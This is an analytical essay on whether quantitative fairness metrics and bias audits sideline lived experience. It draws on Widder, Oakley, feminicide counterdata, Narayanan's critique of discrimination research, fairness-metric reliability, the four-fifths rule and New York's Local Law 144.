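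It is hard to blame numbers for this. The papers should have helped if her team valued research above experience, as should the point about returning users if it valued revenue above everything. Her colleagues may have thought the work was too much trouble, or they may have discounted whatever she said, in which case they might have dismissed a table of error rates from her too.

The best evidence for Widder's reading is the reply she got, "Nobody asked for it." This is a very crude statistic, meaning that no paying customer had made the request. It excluded Widder, who used the headset while building it but was not a customer. This may be reading too much into a brush-off, but if her colleagues meant it seriously, they let a count of requests outweigh her first-hand report.

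The case of a man who made deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people, is closer to what the critique describes. He told Widder that he wanted an "objective" conversation about their benefits and disadvantages. He believed that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography but doubted that this should weigh heavily in the discussion, partly because "no one really knows" how many users were making it. He also thought those videos were less skilful than his colleagues' work. The lack of a figure gave him one reason to set a serious harm aside. A reliable count would have removed that reason, which also shows why campaigners want numbers.

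Widder also describes a team that took personal experience seriously while building a product that scanned users' bodies and reported almost nothing but measurements, such as waist circumference. Team members volunteered as each other's test subjects and talked about how it felt. They designed a tutorial that explained each measurement and warned users that the results might shock them. The team members knew each other well and regarded this care as part of serving customers, which probably made it easier to take personal experience seriously.

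Widder did not ask everyone the same questions, and he says that another researcher might interpret the material differently. The interviews are good evidence that some technologists regard calculated answers as more legitimate than personal ones, but they don't show how common this view is. A reader also can't tell what would have happened without the numbers in any of these cases.

### Does experience have to lose?

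Widder argues that practices such as model cards risk legitimising AI ethics "in equal and opposite measure" to the extent that they marginalise lived experience. Taken literally, this means that numbers gain exactly as much authority as lived experience loses. The interviews could not establish this, because they do not measure either amount. The phrase is probably best read as a warning about the direction of the effect.

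In some cases, numbers may make affected people's accounts more credible, because believing one source more does not require believing another less. Two witnesses who independently describe the same robbery make each other more believable. The stories and the count in ProPublica's investigation supported each other in the same way.

Time and staff are limited. If a dashboard takes up fifty minutes of an hour's meeting, at most ten are left for users' complaints. People may also have to choose when a number and other evidence conflict, and Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that they will then lean towards the option the number favours. In the small study of fairness toolkits, participants paid about as much attention to wider harms after learning to use a toolkit as before, but none of them had to choose between a metric and a complaint.

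Numbers and testimony probably strengthen each other when they agree. The critique that relying on numbers devalues what affected people know is most convincing when the two conflict, for example when error rates are nearly equal across groups but people in one group keep complaining.

Widder makes a milder claim in places. He borrows the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house", but says that by the tool he means false neutrality, not quantification itself. He wants researchers to state what their numbers cannot show. This version is easier to accept, but it gives up the zero-sum claim, because if researchers can use numbers and still consider other knowledge, then using numbers does not in itself exclude that knowledge.

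### Why a feminist critic took up statistics

The British sociologist Ann Oakley knows both sides of this argument. In the 1970s she interviewed women who were having their first babies. The textbook advice was for interviewers to keep their personalities out of the conversation and not to answer questions. But when a frightened pregnant woman asked her in 1974 which hole the baby comes out of, Oakley saw no reason to refuse to tell her. Her later critique of the textbook method became her most quoted work, and many feminists took it as an argument for qualitative research.

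Oakley later ran large randomised trials. In NCRM's *In conversation with Ann Oakley* (2010), a public discussion at a research methods festival, she recalls a speaker in Sweden saying that there was an old Oakley and a new one, and that the speaker preferred the old one. Oakley sees no contradiction. She says she has always started with a question and looked for a suitable way to answer it.

Oakley's main example is DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to many thousands of women to prevent miscarriage. Studies that used past patients for comparison suggested that it worked. When a woman who took it had a live baby, people credited the drug. But by her account, it reduced the chance of a live birth in randomised trials, which compared similar women with and without the drug. It also caused vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters.

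No woman could have discovered this from her own pregnancy, however carefully doctors listened to her, because she could not know what would have happened without the drug. Someone turned down by an algorithm faces a similar problem in finding out whether it would have accepted her as a member of another group. But the studies that misled doctors about DES were also quantitative, so the case is a reason to make fair comparisons, not to prefer numbers in general.

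A Times Higher Education review of a collection of Oakley's work reports her broader argument that women and minority groups need quantitative research because, without it, they will struggle to tell personal experience from collective oppression. The virtual-reality engineer had a similar worry, that people would ask whether her view came only from her being "a unique person".

*Gendered lessons in ivory towers* relays an answer from the feminist methodologists Caroline Ramazanoglu and Janet Holland, who accept that one person's experience is always limited but argue that it can reveal power relations that would otherwise stay hidden. How much this helps depends on what someone wants to show. The engineer needed no survey to show that the headset gave her white hands, because anyone could check by putting it on. But she would have needed more than her own experience to show how many users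 minded, or how much.

Testimony can also conflict. In one project, Oakley interviewed fathers while a colleague separately interviewed the mothers in the same families. One father talked for two hours without mentioning that his wife had just been in hospital with breast cancer. Users of a product can differ too. If some women of colour liked the grey hands, a company that relied only on testimony could quote them and leave out the engineer. A decent survey would make such selective quoting harder, though it would not settle whose preference should prevail.

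Oakley has also used statistics to defend what women told her. Doctors often blame depression after childbirth on hormones or on something wrong with the mother's psychology. In *Women Confined*, Oakley analysed her interviews statistically and argued that these women were reacting much as anybody would to surgery, lost sleep and a demanding new job they had not been trained for. Her analysis supported the women's own explanation over the doctors'.

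Another of Oakley's figures was received no better. In a later interview, NCRM's *In Conversation with Ann Oakley*, she describes estimating with the researcher Cynthia Cockburn that the country would save £42 billion a year if men committed crime only as often as women. Some readers accused them of hating men, and the television journalist Jon Snow was interested but told them the figure was not newsworthy. This response fits Fricker's account better than the idea that a number guarantees a hearing, since prejudice against a speaker, or hostility to what she says, can persist even when she brings a different kind of evidence.

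Counting is also not the only way to find out that an experience is common. After Oakley published books about her own life, many readers wrote to say that she had described theirs. She could not learn from their letters how widespread the experiences were, but these readers at least learned that they were not alone.

### Counting the dead

The best examples of affected people using numbers for themselves may come from outside algorithmic fairness. Activists across the Americas and in Spain keep their own records of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people from ten such projects in six countries for *Feminicide and counterdata production*.

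Official figures were often missing or incomplete. The Brazilian project Uma por Uma found dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities had classified as feminicides. Most of the activists relied mainly on news reports, although they knew that reporters often repeated biased police accounts. Some found cases by searching for the prejudiced phrases that newspapers used.

The activists also used local knowledge to decide what to record. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, which documents missing and murdered Indigenous people, notes whether a woman was killed within 50 miles of an extractive industry such as mining. Indigenous communities had reported that sexual violence rose around such sites. Officials compiling a homicide database would have had little reason to include that information.

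The institute's Annita Lucchesi remembered a daughter who cried when she learned that the database would include her mother. She said her mother had felt unimportant all her life, and that it meant a great deal "to finally count to someone". The daughter experienced her mother's inclusion as recognition, although a common complaint about quantification is that it reduces people to rows in a spreadsheet.

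The activists also disagreed with Widder's engineer about automation. The engineer wanted to remove people from the process because they might answer differently, but the activists saw this as a reason to keep them involved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Catherine D'Ignazio says her team considered building a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and add them to a database. The activists did not want this because they thought bearing witness to each death was part of the work, even though it was distressing. They also used different definitions of feminicide, and wanted a person to decide whether each case met them.

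The activists' counts also brought them authority. Journalists now go to them for information, and some of the activists have become recognised experts. This is good evidence that affected communities can use numbers without handing the subject over to outside experts. But the interviews do not show how often the counts changed what governments did. Two of the ten projects had ended and another had paused. Several of the researchers were also committed to the cause, including one activist whose own project was in the study, and they acknowledge that they did not set out to evaluate the activists' work.

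*Mourning and Numbers*, based on 40 interviews with feminists in Brazil, reports that they count killings of women to mourn and honour the victims, but also criticise quantification for erasing the women's personal stories.

Company metrics do not necessarily work in the same way. The activists chose the categories, collected the data and knew why each name was there. People affected by a lender's algorithm usually have no say over which errors the lender reports or how it defines their group. Murdered women also cannot testify, so a count of their deaths does not compete with their testimony, although it may compete with their families' stories. D'Ignazio's research provides strong evidence that counting people need not devalue what they know, but much less evidence about what happens when the company that built a system also does the counting.

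### A score for being disbelieved

Some researchers have proposed measuring epistemic injustice itself. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point out that a platform can satisfy ordinary fairness metrics and still leave some users with little chance of being heard or believed. They define an epistemic deficit as the gap between an ideal condition and the actual one:

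Deficit = |ideal − actual|

The ideal for avoiding testimonial injustice is that a speaker's credibility matches her reliability. Suppose 80% of the fault reports from one group of users are accurate, but a company's support system treats each report as having a 50% chance of being right. The group's credibility deficit is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the system treats a second group's reports the same way, and 50% of those are accurate, it does an injustice only to the first group. A test for equal treatment would miss this injustice because both groups receive the same credibility.

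Quaresmini and colleagues then borrow indices from economics to describe how unevenly something like credibility is distributed. One is the Gini index, which is half the average difference between pairs of people, divided by the average score (each person is also paired with herself). If four users have credibility scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, half the average difference is 0.15 and the average score is 0.5, so the index is 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3. The result is the same whether the two low scores belong to two women or to a woman and a man, so an auditor needs a different index to find out whether one group is doing worse.

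Their simulation had 100 people in two equal groups on a social network. In one version, the platform repeatedly boosted the influence of one group, and in another it boosted a random half of the population. Favouring one group caused less overall inequality in attention than the random boost, but much more separation between the groups. Someone who looked only at the Gini index, which measures overall inequality, could conclude that favouritism was the fairer policy.

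A measure like this could still reveal harms that no individual can see. A woman whose posts reach few readers cannot tell whether the platform is treating her worse than equally reliable men. A comparison across thousands of users might show that it is, and she would then have better grounds for complaint. The proposal shares these advantages with the study of the health algorithm.

It is hard to find out how reliable people are. Suppose the company checks fault reports against its usage logs and can confirm only half of the accurate ones. It will put the first group's reliability at 40% when it is really 80%. Since the support system gives those users 50% credibility, the company will conclude that it believes them slightly too much. This can happen without any dishonesty if the company trusts its own records more than the people telling it that the records are incomplete, which is close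 to what Dotson describes.

Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only part of the wrong, and that a poor stand-in for credibility or reliability could hide the harm it is meant to reveal. They have tested the indices only on simulated people, so nobody yet knows whether a platform could find good stand-ins.

Used alongside complaints, the proposal answers part of the critique by directing attention to whether people get the credibility they deserve. But it repeats the problem if an institution won't listen until it has a deficit score. A score would not have helped the virtual-reality engineer, who was one person making one complaint that her colleagues could have checked by looking at the hands. A company could also reduce its deficit by lowering its estimate of how reliable people are, without believing them any more than before.

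## What discrimination can a correct statistic fail to show?

Some quantitative researchers have a different worry from Widder's. They think the usual statistical methods are bad at finding discrimination, even when the calculations are correct. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued this in his 2022 lecture. ProPublica's COMPAS investigation had helped draw him into the field, and he was delighted then that data would replace anecdotes. He now thinks that quantitative methods, as researchers currently use them, mostly justify the status quo and do more harm than good, though he still uses them.

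He gives seven reasons. Researchers assume there is no discrimination until somebody proves it. They rely on data from a single moment, which often come from the organisation under suspicion. They explain disparities away and then recommend changes in the wrong place. They overestimate their own objectivity, and policymakers adopt their narrow definition of discrimination.

### Who has to prove it?

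About 7% of the staff of Fortune 500 companies are Black, compared with about 1% of the chief executives. Narayanan thinks discrimination probably explains the whole difference, but a quantitative researcher is not supposed to conclude that from two percentages. The difference could also arise if Black employees were less likely to want the job.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data count strongly against it. In studies of discrimination, the null hypothesis is nearly always that there is no discrimination. Narayanan points out that nothing in the scientific method requires this. Researchers could presume that a large disparity comes from discrimination and leave it to others to show that it doesn't. Under the usual null hypothesis, people who allege discrimination have to prove it in each new setting, however much evidence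 they have from elsewhere.

He compares this with what scientists said when new covid variants arrived. Some said there was no evidence that the vaccines worked against the variants, while others said there was no evidence that the vaccines worked any less well. Both statements were true, but only the first gave people a reason to skip the vaccine.

Narayanan is right that making "no difference" the default is a choice, and that it favours whoever gains from doing nothing. But the choice has a practical basis, because "no difference" predicts a gap of exactly zero, so a researcher can calculate how surprising the data would be if it were true. "Discrimination caused this" predicts no particular gap until someone specifies how much discrimination there is. Treating a failure to find discrimination as a finding that there was none is the hardest habit to defend.

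In a significance test, the burden of proof stays on the person alleging discrimination throughout. In a US disparate impact case, it shifts to the employer once the plaintiff has shown a disparity. An employer who then cannot justify its practice loses, even if nobody has established exactly what caused the disparity. Narayanan calls this approach "a real epistemic innovation", although he thinks the law falls far short of its ideals in other ways. Courts have not abandoned the null hypothesis, since they still often ask whether chance could explain a disparity, but they also consider the employer's justification.

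### How a bias of 2.5% could produce a sevenfold gap

Narayanan imagines a company where it takes 20 years of good quarterly reviews to rise from an entry-level job to chief executive. Managers are slightly biased, so a white employee's review is 2.5% better than that of a Black colleague who did equally well. If the advantage compounds like interest, after 80 reviews it comes to

1.025⁸⁰ ≈ 7.2

| Years | Reviews | White employee's accumulated advantage |
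|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 40 | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 60 | 4.4 times |
| 20 | 80 | 7.2 times |

If white employees were 7.2 times as likely as Black employees to become chief executives, a workforce that was 7% Black would produce a group of chief executives that was about 1% Black, which is roughly the share in the Fortune 500.

To detect the bias from the reviews themselves, Narayanan roughly estimates that a researcher would need tens of thousands of them. The number depends on how much scores vary. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average, is 25% of the average score. The bias is then a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of reviews they need, each from a different employee, is

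N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.07 × 0.93 × 0.1²) ≈ 12,000

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions, 0.07 and 0.93 are the two groups' shares of the staff, and 0.1 is the bias, measured in standard deviations.

A company with 1,000 employees, 70 of them Black, falls far short of that number. A test on one round of its reviews would miss the bias about 87% of the time, so someone who had thought the bias 50% likely should still think it 48% likely after a negative result. But a report of "no significant difference" could easily end the discussion.

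Narayanan goes too far when he says that discrimination like this would be "practically invisible to quantitative methods". Many Fortune 500 companies employ far more than 12,000 people, and could find a 2.5% difference in a single quarter if they looked. Explaining the difference would be harder, because accurate reviews of a group that had done slightly worse would show the same difference as biased reviews, however many reviews the company collected. The company would need other evidence, such as how managers grade identical pieces of work under different names.

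The sevenfold gap also depends on an unstated assumption that a person's chance of promotion is proportional to the product of their scores. If the company added the 80 scores instead, the white employee's total would be only 2.5% higher. A small difference in totals can still matter when few people get promoted. Suppose scores vary only through luck, and the company promotes anyone whose total would reach the top tenth among white employees. It would promote 10% of white employees and about 1.5% of Black employees. But if half the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, it would promote almost 8% of Black employees. A tiny bias can therefore produce a large gap, depending on how the company promotes people.

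The example has a good reply even on Narayanan's own assumption. If the smaller company had hired its 1,000 employees together and a researcher had followed them for ten years, the advantage would be 2.7-fold by the end. If 20% of the white employees had reached senior management by then, that would be 186 people, compared with only about 5 of the 70 Black employees. An ordinary test would usually detect a gap that large. Much of the fault therefore lies in the dataset, because one quarter of reviews showed nothing, while a decade of data on the same people would reveal the problem.

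Narayanan largely agrees. He calls data from one system at one time "snapshots" and wants researchers to put more effort into following people over time. The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing study has followed a few thousand disadvantaged children and their families for over 20 years, which has taken tens of thousands of hours of researchers' time. Other researchers matched surnames to tax records in Florence and found that families who were rich 600 years ago are still richer today. An employee who thinks her reviews are biased can't wait decades for this kind of evidence.

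### Data from the organisation under suspicion

Narayanan admits that he and most other senior quantitative researchers tell students to fit their questions to existing datasets. He says students who start with a question and then look for data fail nine times out of ten. This practice gives whoever owns the data a lot of influence. When critics complained that technology companies employed few female, Black or minority engineers, the companies published figures for their whole workforce. Those figures could be accurate and still not answer the complaint, which was about engineers, who have the best-paid and most prestigious jobs.

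He nearly helped Uber do something similar. The company asked him to test whether someone could identify people from supposedly anonymous trip records. He was excited to get the data, but the project fell through for administrative reasons. He later concluded that Uber had wanted a report on the privacy risks so that it could resist regulators who were asking for the same records. If he is right about the company's motives, a careful and correct report would have helped keep evidence from regulators who needed it.

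Data can also miss discrimination that happens before anyone applies. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of predominantly white firms, which found that hiring through employees' referrals made a Black hire nearly 75% less likely than hiring through newspaper advertisements. Such a firm might treat all its applicants equally, and an analysis of its applications would show no discrimination because the data would not include people who never heard about the job.

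That study was quantitative too, so this is not a reason to prefer other methods. Companies can also restrict testimony, for instance by making departing employees sign confidentiality agreements. Laws that give investigators access to an organisation's records and staff would help with both kinds of evidence.

### Why did women earn less driving for Uber?

Several of these complaints apply to the study of Uber drivers. It covered almost 1.9 million of them between January 2015 and March 2017, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Driving up wages*. The 7% gap between men's and women's hourly earnings was surprising because all drivers in a market charge the same rate and the algorithm that offers them trips ignores gender.

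The researchers divided the gap among possible causes. Men drove 2.2% faster and so completed more trips, which accounted for nearly half the gap. Drivers with more experience earned more because they knew when to work and which trips to accept. Men had more experience because they drove longer hours and were less likely to quit, although women learned just as much from each trip. Women also drove less in some lucrative but less safe areas, mainly because they lived elsewhere. Riders' cancellations made no significant difference. Speed, experience and location accounted for the entire gap, so the researchers described Uber as a setting "with no gender discrimination".

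Narayanan and his textbook co-authors accept the calculations but dispute that conclusion. Women might quit because riders harass them, in which case their lack of experience is partly a result of discrimination. They might avoid certain areas because those are dangerous for women. Even speed might not be a simple preference, because riders may think a woman who drives fast is aggressive and give her a lower rating. These suggestions are reasonable, but the textbook offers them only as plausible interpretations. In the lecture, Narayanan introduces several of them with "surely", though he has no more data on harassment than the researchers did.

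His most striking criticism is that the paper spends 71 pages on a 7% gap and ignores a 170% one, since women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave. That cannot be true of drivers' first six months, when 65% of men and more than 76% of women quit, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Those rates make women about 1.2 times as likely to leave. The textbook gives 2.7 as the gap in the "participation rate", which is a different measure. The difference in quitting still deserved an explanation, but it was much smaller than he suggests.

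Narayanan also says that someone who accepted the paper's explanations would either do nothing or decide that women should drive faster. But John List, an economist who co-wrote the paper, said that women face more constraints, such as taking children to school, and that policymakers should try to ease them.

List's remedy would leave Uber as it is. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the company itself could make harassment easier to report and respond to it more strongly, warn drivers who speed, and teach all drivers the strategies that experienced drivers use. People who disagree about whether the pay gap is discrimination could still agree to try these changes.

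### What should a comparison hold constant?

The disagreement over Uber is partly about control variables, the factors a researcher holds constant when comparing groups. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women drive for a company that pays experienced drivers more.

| | Hourly earnings | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers | $20 | 40 | 70 |
| Experienced drivers | $25 | 60 | 30 |
| Average hourly earnings | | $23.00 | $21.50 |

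Women earn 6.5% less than men on average, but the same as men with similar experience. Both results are correct. The second comparison gives a fairer picture of how the company treats women if they have less experience because they joined recently, but it hides the harm if riders drove experienced women out. The table doesn't show which of these happened.

Experiments can also miss discrimination based on traits they hold constant. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, a white-sounding name helped an applicant as much as eight more years of experience. But Narayanan points out that the paired résumés had the same neighbourhoods, so the study could not detect employers who rejected people from the "wrong part of town". In another study, Black and white testers in the same outfits bargained for cars, and salespeople quoted the Black testers higher prices. If salespeople also judge customers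 by how they dress, the real difference could be larger.

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of controls. Many lawyers and social scientists look for discrimination by imagining two people identical except for race. One US court, according to an essay in the magazine Phenomenal World (2019), asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann objects that holding everything else the same may remove much of what race is.

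She calls discrimination "a thick ethical concept", meaning one that both describes an action and evaluates it, as "cruel" does. In her view, a researcher can't recognise discrimination without an account of what race means in a particular society and a moral theory of what is fair there. A later essay in Phenomenal World (2020) adds that without such a theory, the line between "direct" and "indirect" effects of race is ambiguous. Suppose an employer never hires from historically Black universities. One researcher could call this an effect of race, while another could control for university and report that race had no effect.

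Other philosophers want to keep the causal approach. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race caused her worse treatment. They propose a causal model meant to handle the objection that nobody can separate race from the rest of a person's social position. Many social scientists avoid this objection by studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change by changing a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether that effect is the same as "disparate treatment", the US legal term for treating someone worse because of their race. The answer could affect court cases, where these studies might establish or discredit a claim.

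The critique barely weakens the résumé study. Under almost any theory of discrimination, it is wrong for an employer to call Greg and ignore Jamal when their résumés differ only in the name. But equal numbers of calls would not have cleared employers who reject people by neighbourhood. Experiments that hold nearly everything constant are therefore better at proving discrimination than at ruling it out.

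Researchers still need controls. A hospital's average pay for men and women mixes surgeons with receptionists, so checking whether it underpays female surgeons requires comparing them with male surgeons. If the hospital has also made it harder for women to become surgeons, that comparison will miss it. A researcher can report the pay gap both overall and among surgeons, and explain why each control is there. Readers who think the hospital is responsible for who becomes a surgeon will then know to look at the overall gap.

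Narayanan thinks it is a "fool's errand" to separate discrimination from inequality, and suggests treating any inequality that perpetuates itself as discrimination. This is sensible advice about what to study, since it would lead researchers to investigate why women leave Uber. It is less helpful to a court, which has to decide which inequalities Uber should pay for.

### Changing the wrong thing

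Even when researchers find a real disparity, removing it may not help much. Some courts use risk tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing. If a developer equalised such a tool's false positive rates, Narayanan would still object to jailing people for what they might do, especially when the predictions are only slightly better than chance.

Researchers studied why so many people in New York missed court after receiving a summons for a low-level offence. One major reason was that the form was confusing. The researchers redesigned it and sent people text messages about their court dates, and far fewer people missed court. A fairness metric for the prediction tool would not have pointed to these changes. But the study was quantitative, and Narayanan cites it as an example of what such work can achieve.

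Narayanan thinks a narrow measure can also change what policymakers mean by discrimination, an effect some scholars call performativity. His example is software meant to predict job performance from a short video. One company's marketing material shows a candidate with an overall score of 8.98, and an outside experiment found that a bookshelf in the background could substantially change the scores. Applicants of any race or sex have good reason to object to this. But in his experience, regulators mainly ask whether such a tool selects fewer people from one group, which anyone can calculate from a snapshot of the data.

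This would be displacement, but he offers little evidence for it beyond his own impression of regulators. He does not describe a regulator who stopped worrying about useless hiring tools once disparate impact figures became available. Regulators may also concentrate on disparate impact because that is what the law lets them act on.

### When the metric itself is unreliable

Narayanan estimates that researchers make at least 10 to 20 subjective choices in a typical paper, any of which could substantially change the conclusion. He also says that computer scientists tried for years to agree on one mathematical definition of fairness and failed, partly because the definitions conflict and express different values. His criticism now applies less to the fairness researchers Benbouzid describes, who openly use judgement, than to people who read only their results.

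Jacobs and Wallach explain why more careful arithmetic does not solve this. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so every fairness metric relies on assumptions that connect it to things people can observe. They borrow the social sciences' distinction between validity and reliability. A measure is reliable, roughly, if it gives similar results in similar conditions. Bathroom scales that always add three kilograms are reliable but not valid. Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity also includes the consequences of using a measure, so on their view, performativity would count against a metric as well as against the people who misuse it.

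Some metrics have simpler faults. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their tests of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as shopping and job sites, in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*. Researchers have used more than 30 such metrics. Some cannot be calculated on certain data because they require dividing by zero. Others have a scale from 0 for perfectly fair to 1 for completely unfair, but can never reach either end. If the possible scores actually run from 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is two-thirds of the way from the best possible score to the worst.

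Some metrics give scores close to 0 whatever the system does. For example, a hypothetical job site lists 10,000 vacancies but shows users only 100 of them, all equally often. One way to measure unfairness to employers is the standard deviation of the vacancies' shares of views. Here it is about 0.001, which looks almost perfectly fair on a scale from 0 to 1, although users never see 99% of the vacancies. If the site showed everybody the same single vacancy, the score would still be 0.01.

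Rampisela and colleagues have corrected several metrics by rescaling them so that 0 and 1 are the fairest and least fair results possible. They recommend that anyone who invents a metric work out what would produce its highest and lowest scores and how much it responds to changes. They also found that metrics of fairness between groups cannot replace metrics of fairness between individuals. A corrected metric would show the job site that it was treating vacancies very unequally, but not whether they deserved equal treatment, since some of them might be scams.

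### Which limits would better practice remove?

Narayanan says that "almost none of the limitations" he describes are inherent to quantitative work, though earlier in the lecture he says that compounding inequality creates "inherent difficulties" for it. He seems to be right about most of the limitations. Without giving up numbers, researchers can choose a different null hypothesis, follow people for longer, ask who supplied the data and why, and study the causes of a disparity before recommending a remedy, and regulators can ask whether a hiring tool works at all.

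He also recommends simpler work. When he joined Princeton, he and his students spent about two years trying to detect discrimination in online advertising, recommendations and prices, but their statistical methods were too fragile. They had collected a lot of data on hidden trackers that record what people do online, so they described the trackers instead. Reviewers complained that this was "just measurement". But by his account, the work helped persuade companies such as Apple to restrict tracking and helped motivate new privacy laws.

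Some groups are too small for statistics to show much about discrimination within them, even with better research practice. If 1% of Fortune 500 chief executives are Black, that is five people. Even with perfect data on all five, researchers could not say much about how Black women fare in the job compared with Black men, and they could learn more by interviewing the five executives.

Neither calculation nor testimony can settle which differences between people an employer or a company may act on. Even if women who quit Uber said that riders had driven them out, somebody would still have to decide whether Uber owed them anything for the experience they never gained.

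## What does a passed bias audit leave unanswered?

Regulators need a quick way to decide which employers to look at, even while researchers disagree on how to separate discrimination from other causes of inequality. U.S. regulators have long used the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies would generally treat a hiring practice as suspect if it selected any racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any such group.

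Suppose an employer's hiring tool selects 60 of 600 men and 28 of 400 women:

(28 ÷ 400) ÷ (60 ÷ 600) = 7% ÷ 10% = 0.70

Auditors call the result an impact ratio. This one is below 0.80, which is a warning sign, but it does not show why the tool selected fewer women. A bias audit examines a system and reports the results by group, and in hiring it consists largely of ratios like this one.

### A lottery can pass

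Suppose the employer replaces the tool with a lottery that picks 88 of the 1,000 applicants at random. On average, it picks 8.8% of the men and 8.8% of the women, so the ratio of those rates is 1.0. If 200 of the applicants would do the job well, so would about one in five of those the lottery picks. The table compares the lottery with two possible versions of the original tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Selected people who would do the job well |
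|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works | 60 | 28 | 0.70 | 70 of 88 |
| Tool that doesn't work | 60 | 28 | 0.70 | 18 of 88 |
| Lottery, on average | 53 | 35 | 1.0 | 18 of 88 |

The ratio is the same for the tool that works and the one that doesn't, and it is best for the lottery, which predicts nothing. (A lottery can also fail through bad luck. With these numbers, about a quarter of draws would leave one sex below four-fifths of the other's rate.)

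Disparate impact law began with a case about whether tests worked. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. But the company had to defend its requirements only because they produced a disparity. Under this doctrine, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio near 1.0 will seldom have to explain why it uses the tool at all.

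Narayanan argues that companies selling hiring software have benefited from what bias audits leave untested. Some of their products infer personality from a recorded video interview, or from how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. Bias audits are standard in the industry, and vendors use them as a selling point. As far as he knows, no vendor of such products has let independent auditors test their validity, meaning whether they predict anything about the job.

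The few outside tests are not encouraging. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered all of an interview app's questions in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. An app that made this error equally often for men and women would still have an excellent impact ratio, because the ratio compares results between groups and doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate.

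Narayanan suspects that many employers don't mind if hiring software is poor at predicting who will do well. Ordinary interviews are too, so an employer may lose little by replacing them with software, which saves money and offers a legal defence. Candidates lose more, and he thinks it is demeaning for them to have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work, even if everyone has to do it. Employers use these tools mostly for jobs in places such as shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers and psychologists who build them. A fairness metric that compares only the people who go through one system will not show this difference.

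This looks like displacement, since vendors publicise their evidence on bias and offer no independent evidence on validity. But they might have avoided validity tests anyway, because these are harder to do. An employer has to wait to see how the people it hires perform, and it never finds out how those it rejected would have performed. Narayanan says it is unclear whether the push for fairness in such areas makes things worse or just fails to help.

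### How a guideline became a definition

Many computer scientists treat the four-fifths rule as if it were the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces this to a definition that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. The rule comes from a federal guideline that described what certain agencies would usually regard as evidence in employment cases. Under the 2015 definition, any set of decisions with a ratio of 0.8 or less "has disparate impact", whether the decisions concern jobs, loans or anything else.

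The definition also departs from the guideline by comparing a minority with the majority, rather than comparing each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. If an employer selected 10% of a minority group and 7% of the majority, the ratio would be 0.70 under the guideline, which would trigger a warning, and 1.43 under the definition, which would not.

The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the hiring example, the tool rejected 93% of women and 90% of men. Dividing those rates gives 1.03, which looks like almost no disparity, although the data are the same.

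A court would consider several things that the ratio omits, including which population to use for comparison. Watkins and colleagues imagine a dispute over whether women are under-represented among firefighters in Brooklyn. The right comparison might be the population of Brooklyn, or of all New York City if the fire service recruits citywide. Courts have rejected some claims because the comparison population was too broad.

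Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and the two can give different results. In the hiring example, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 7% against 10% about one time in ten, so the result fails the four-fifths rule but is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A large employer might select 10% of 30,000 men and 9% of 20,000 women. Its ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant because chance would produce one at least that large only about once in 5,000 times.

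The ratio also doesn't show whether the disparity is justified. In lending, regulators may ask for evidence that the lender chose the least discriminatory model that still met its business needs. A lender that finds a better alternative has to switch to it and then check the new model in the same way.

Software has spread the shortcut. Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven fairness products they examined recommended an 80% threshold. One toolkit, Aequitas, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates, and labelled a system within it as one that would "pass". Another described four-fifths as a legal requirement. Microsoft's Fairlearn included no recommended threshold, but a data scientist who looked for one there took 80% from a rival toolkit instead. These products may help explain why the engineers who asked an ethics worker for a threshold suggested 80%.

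### What New York makes employers publish

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use certain automated tools in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year.

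According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must post the latest audit results on their websites, including selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The audit must cover combinations of sex and race too, so it could reveal the kind of discrimination against Black women that Crenshaw described.

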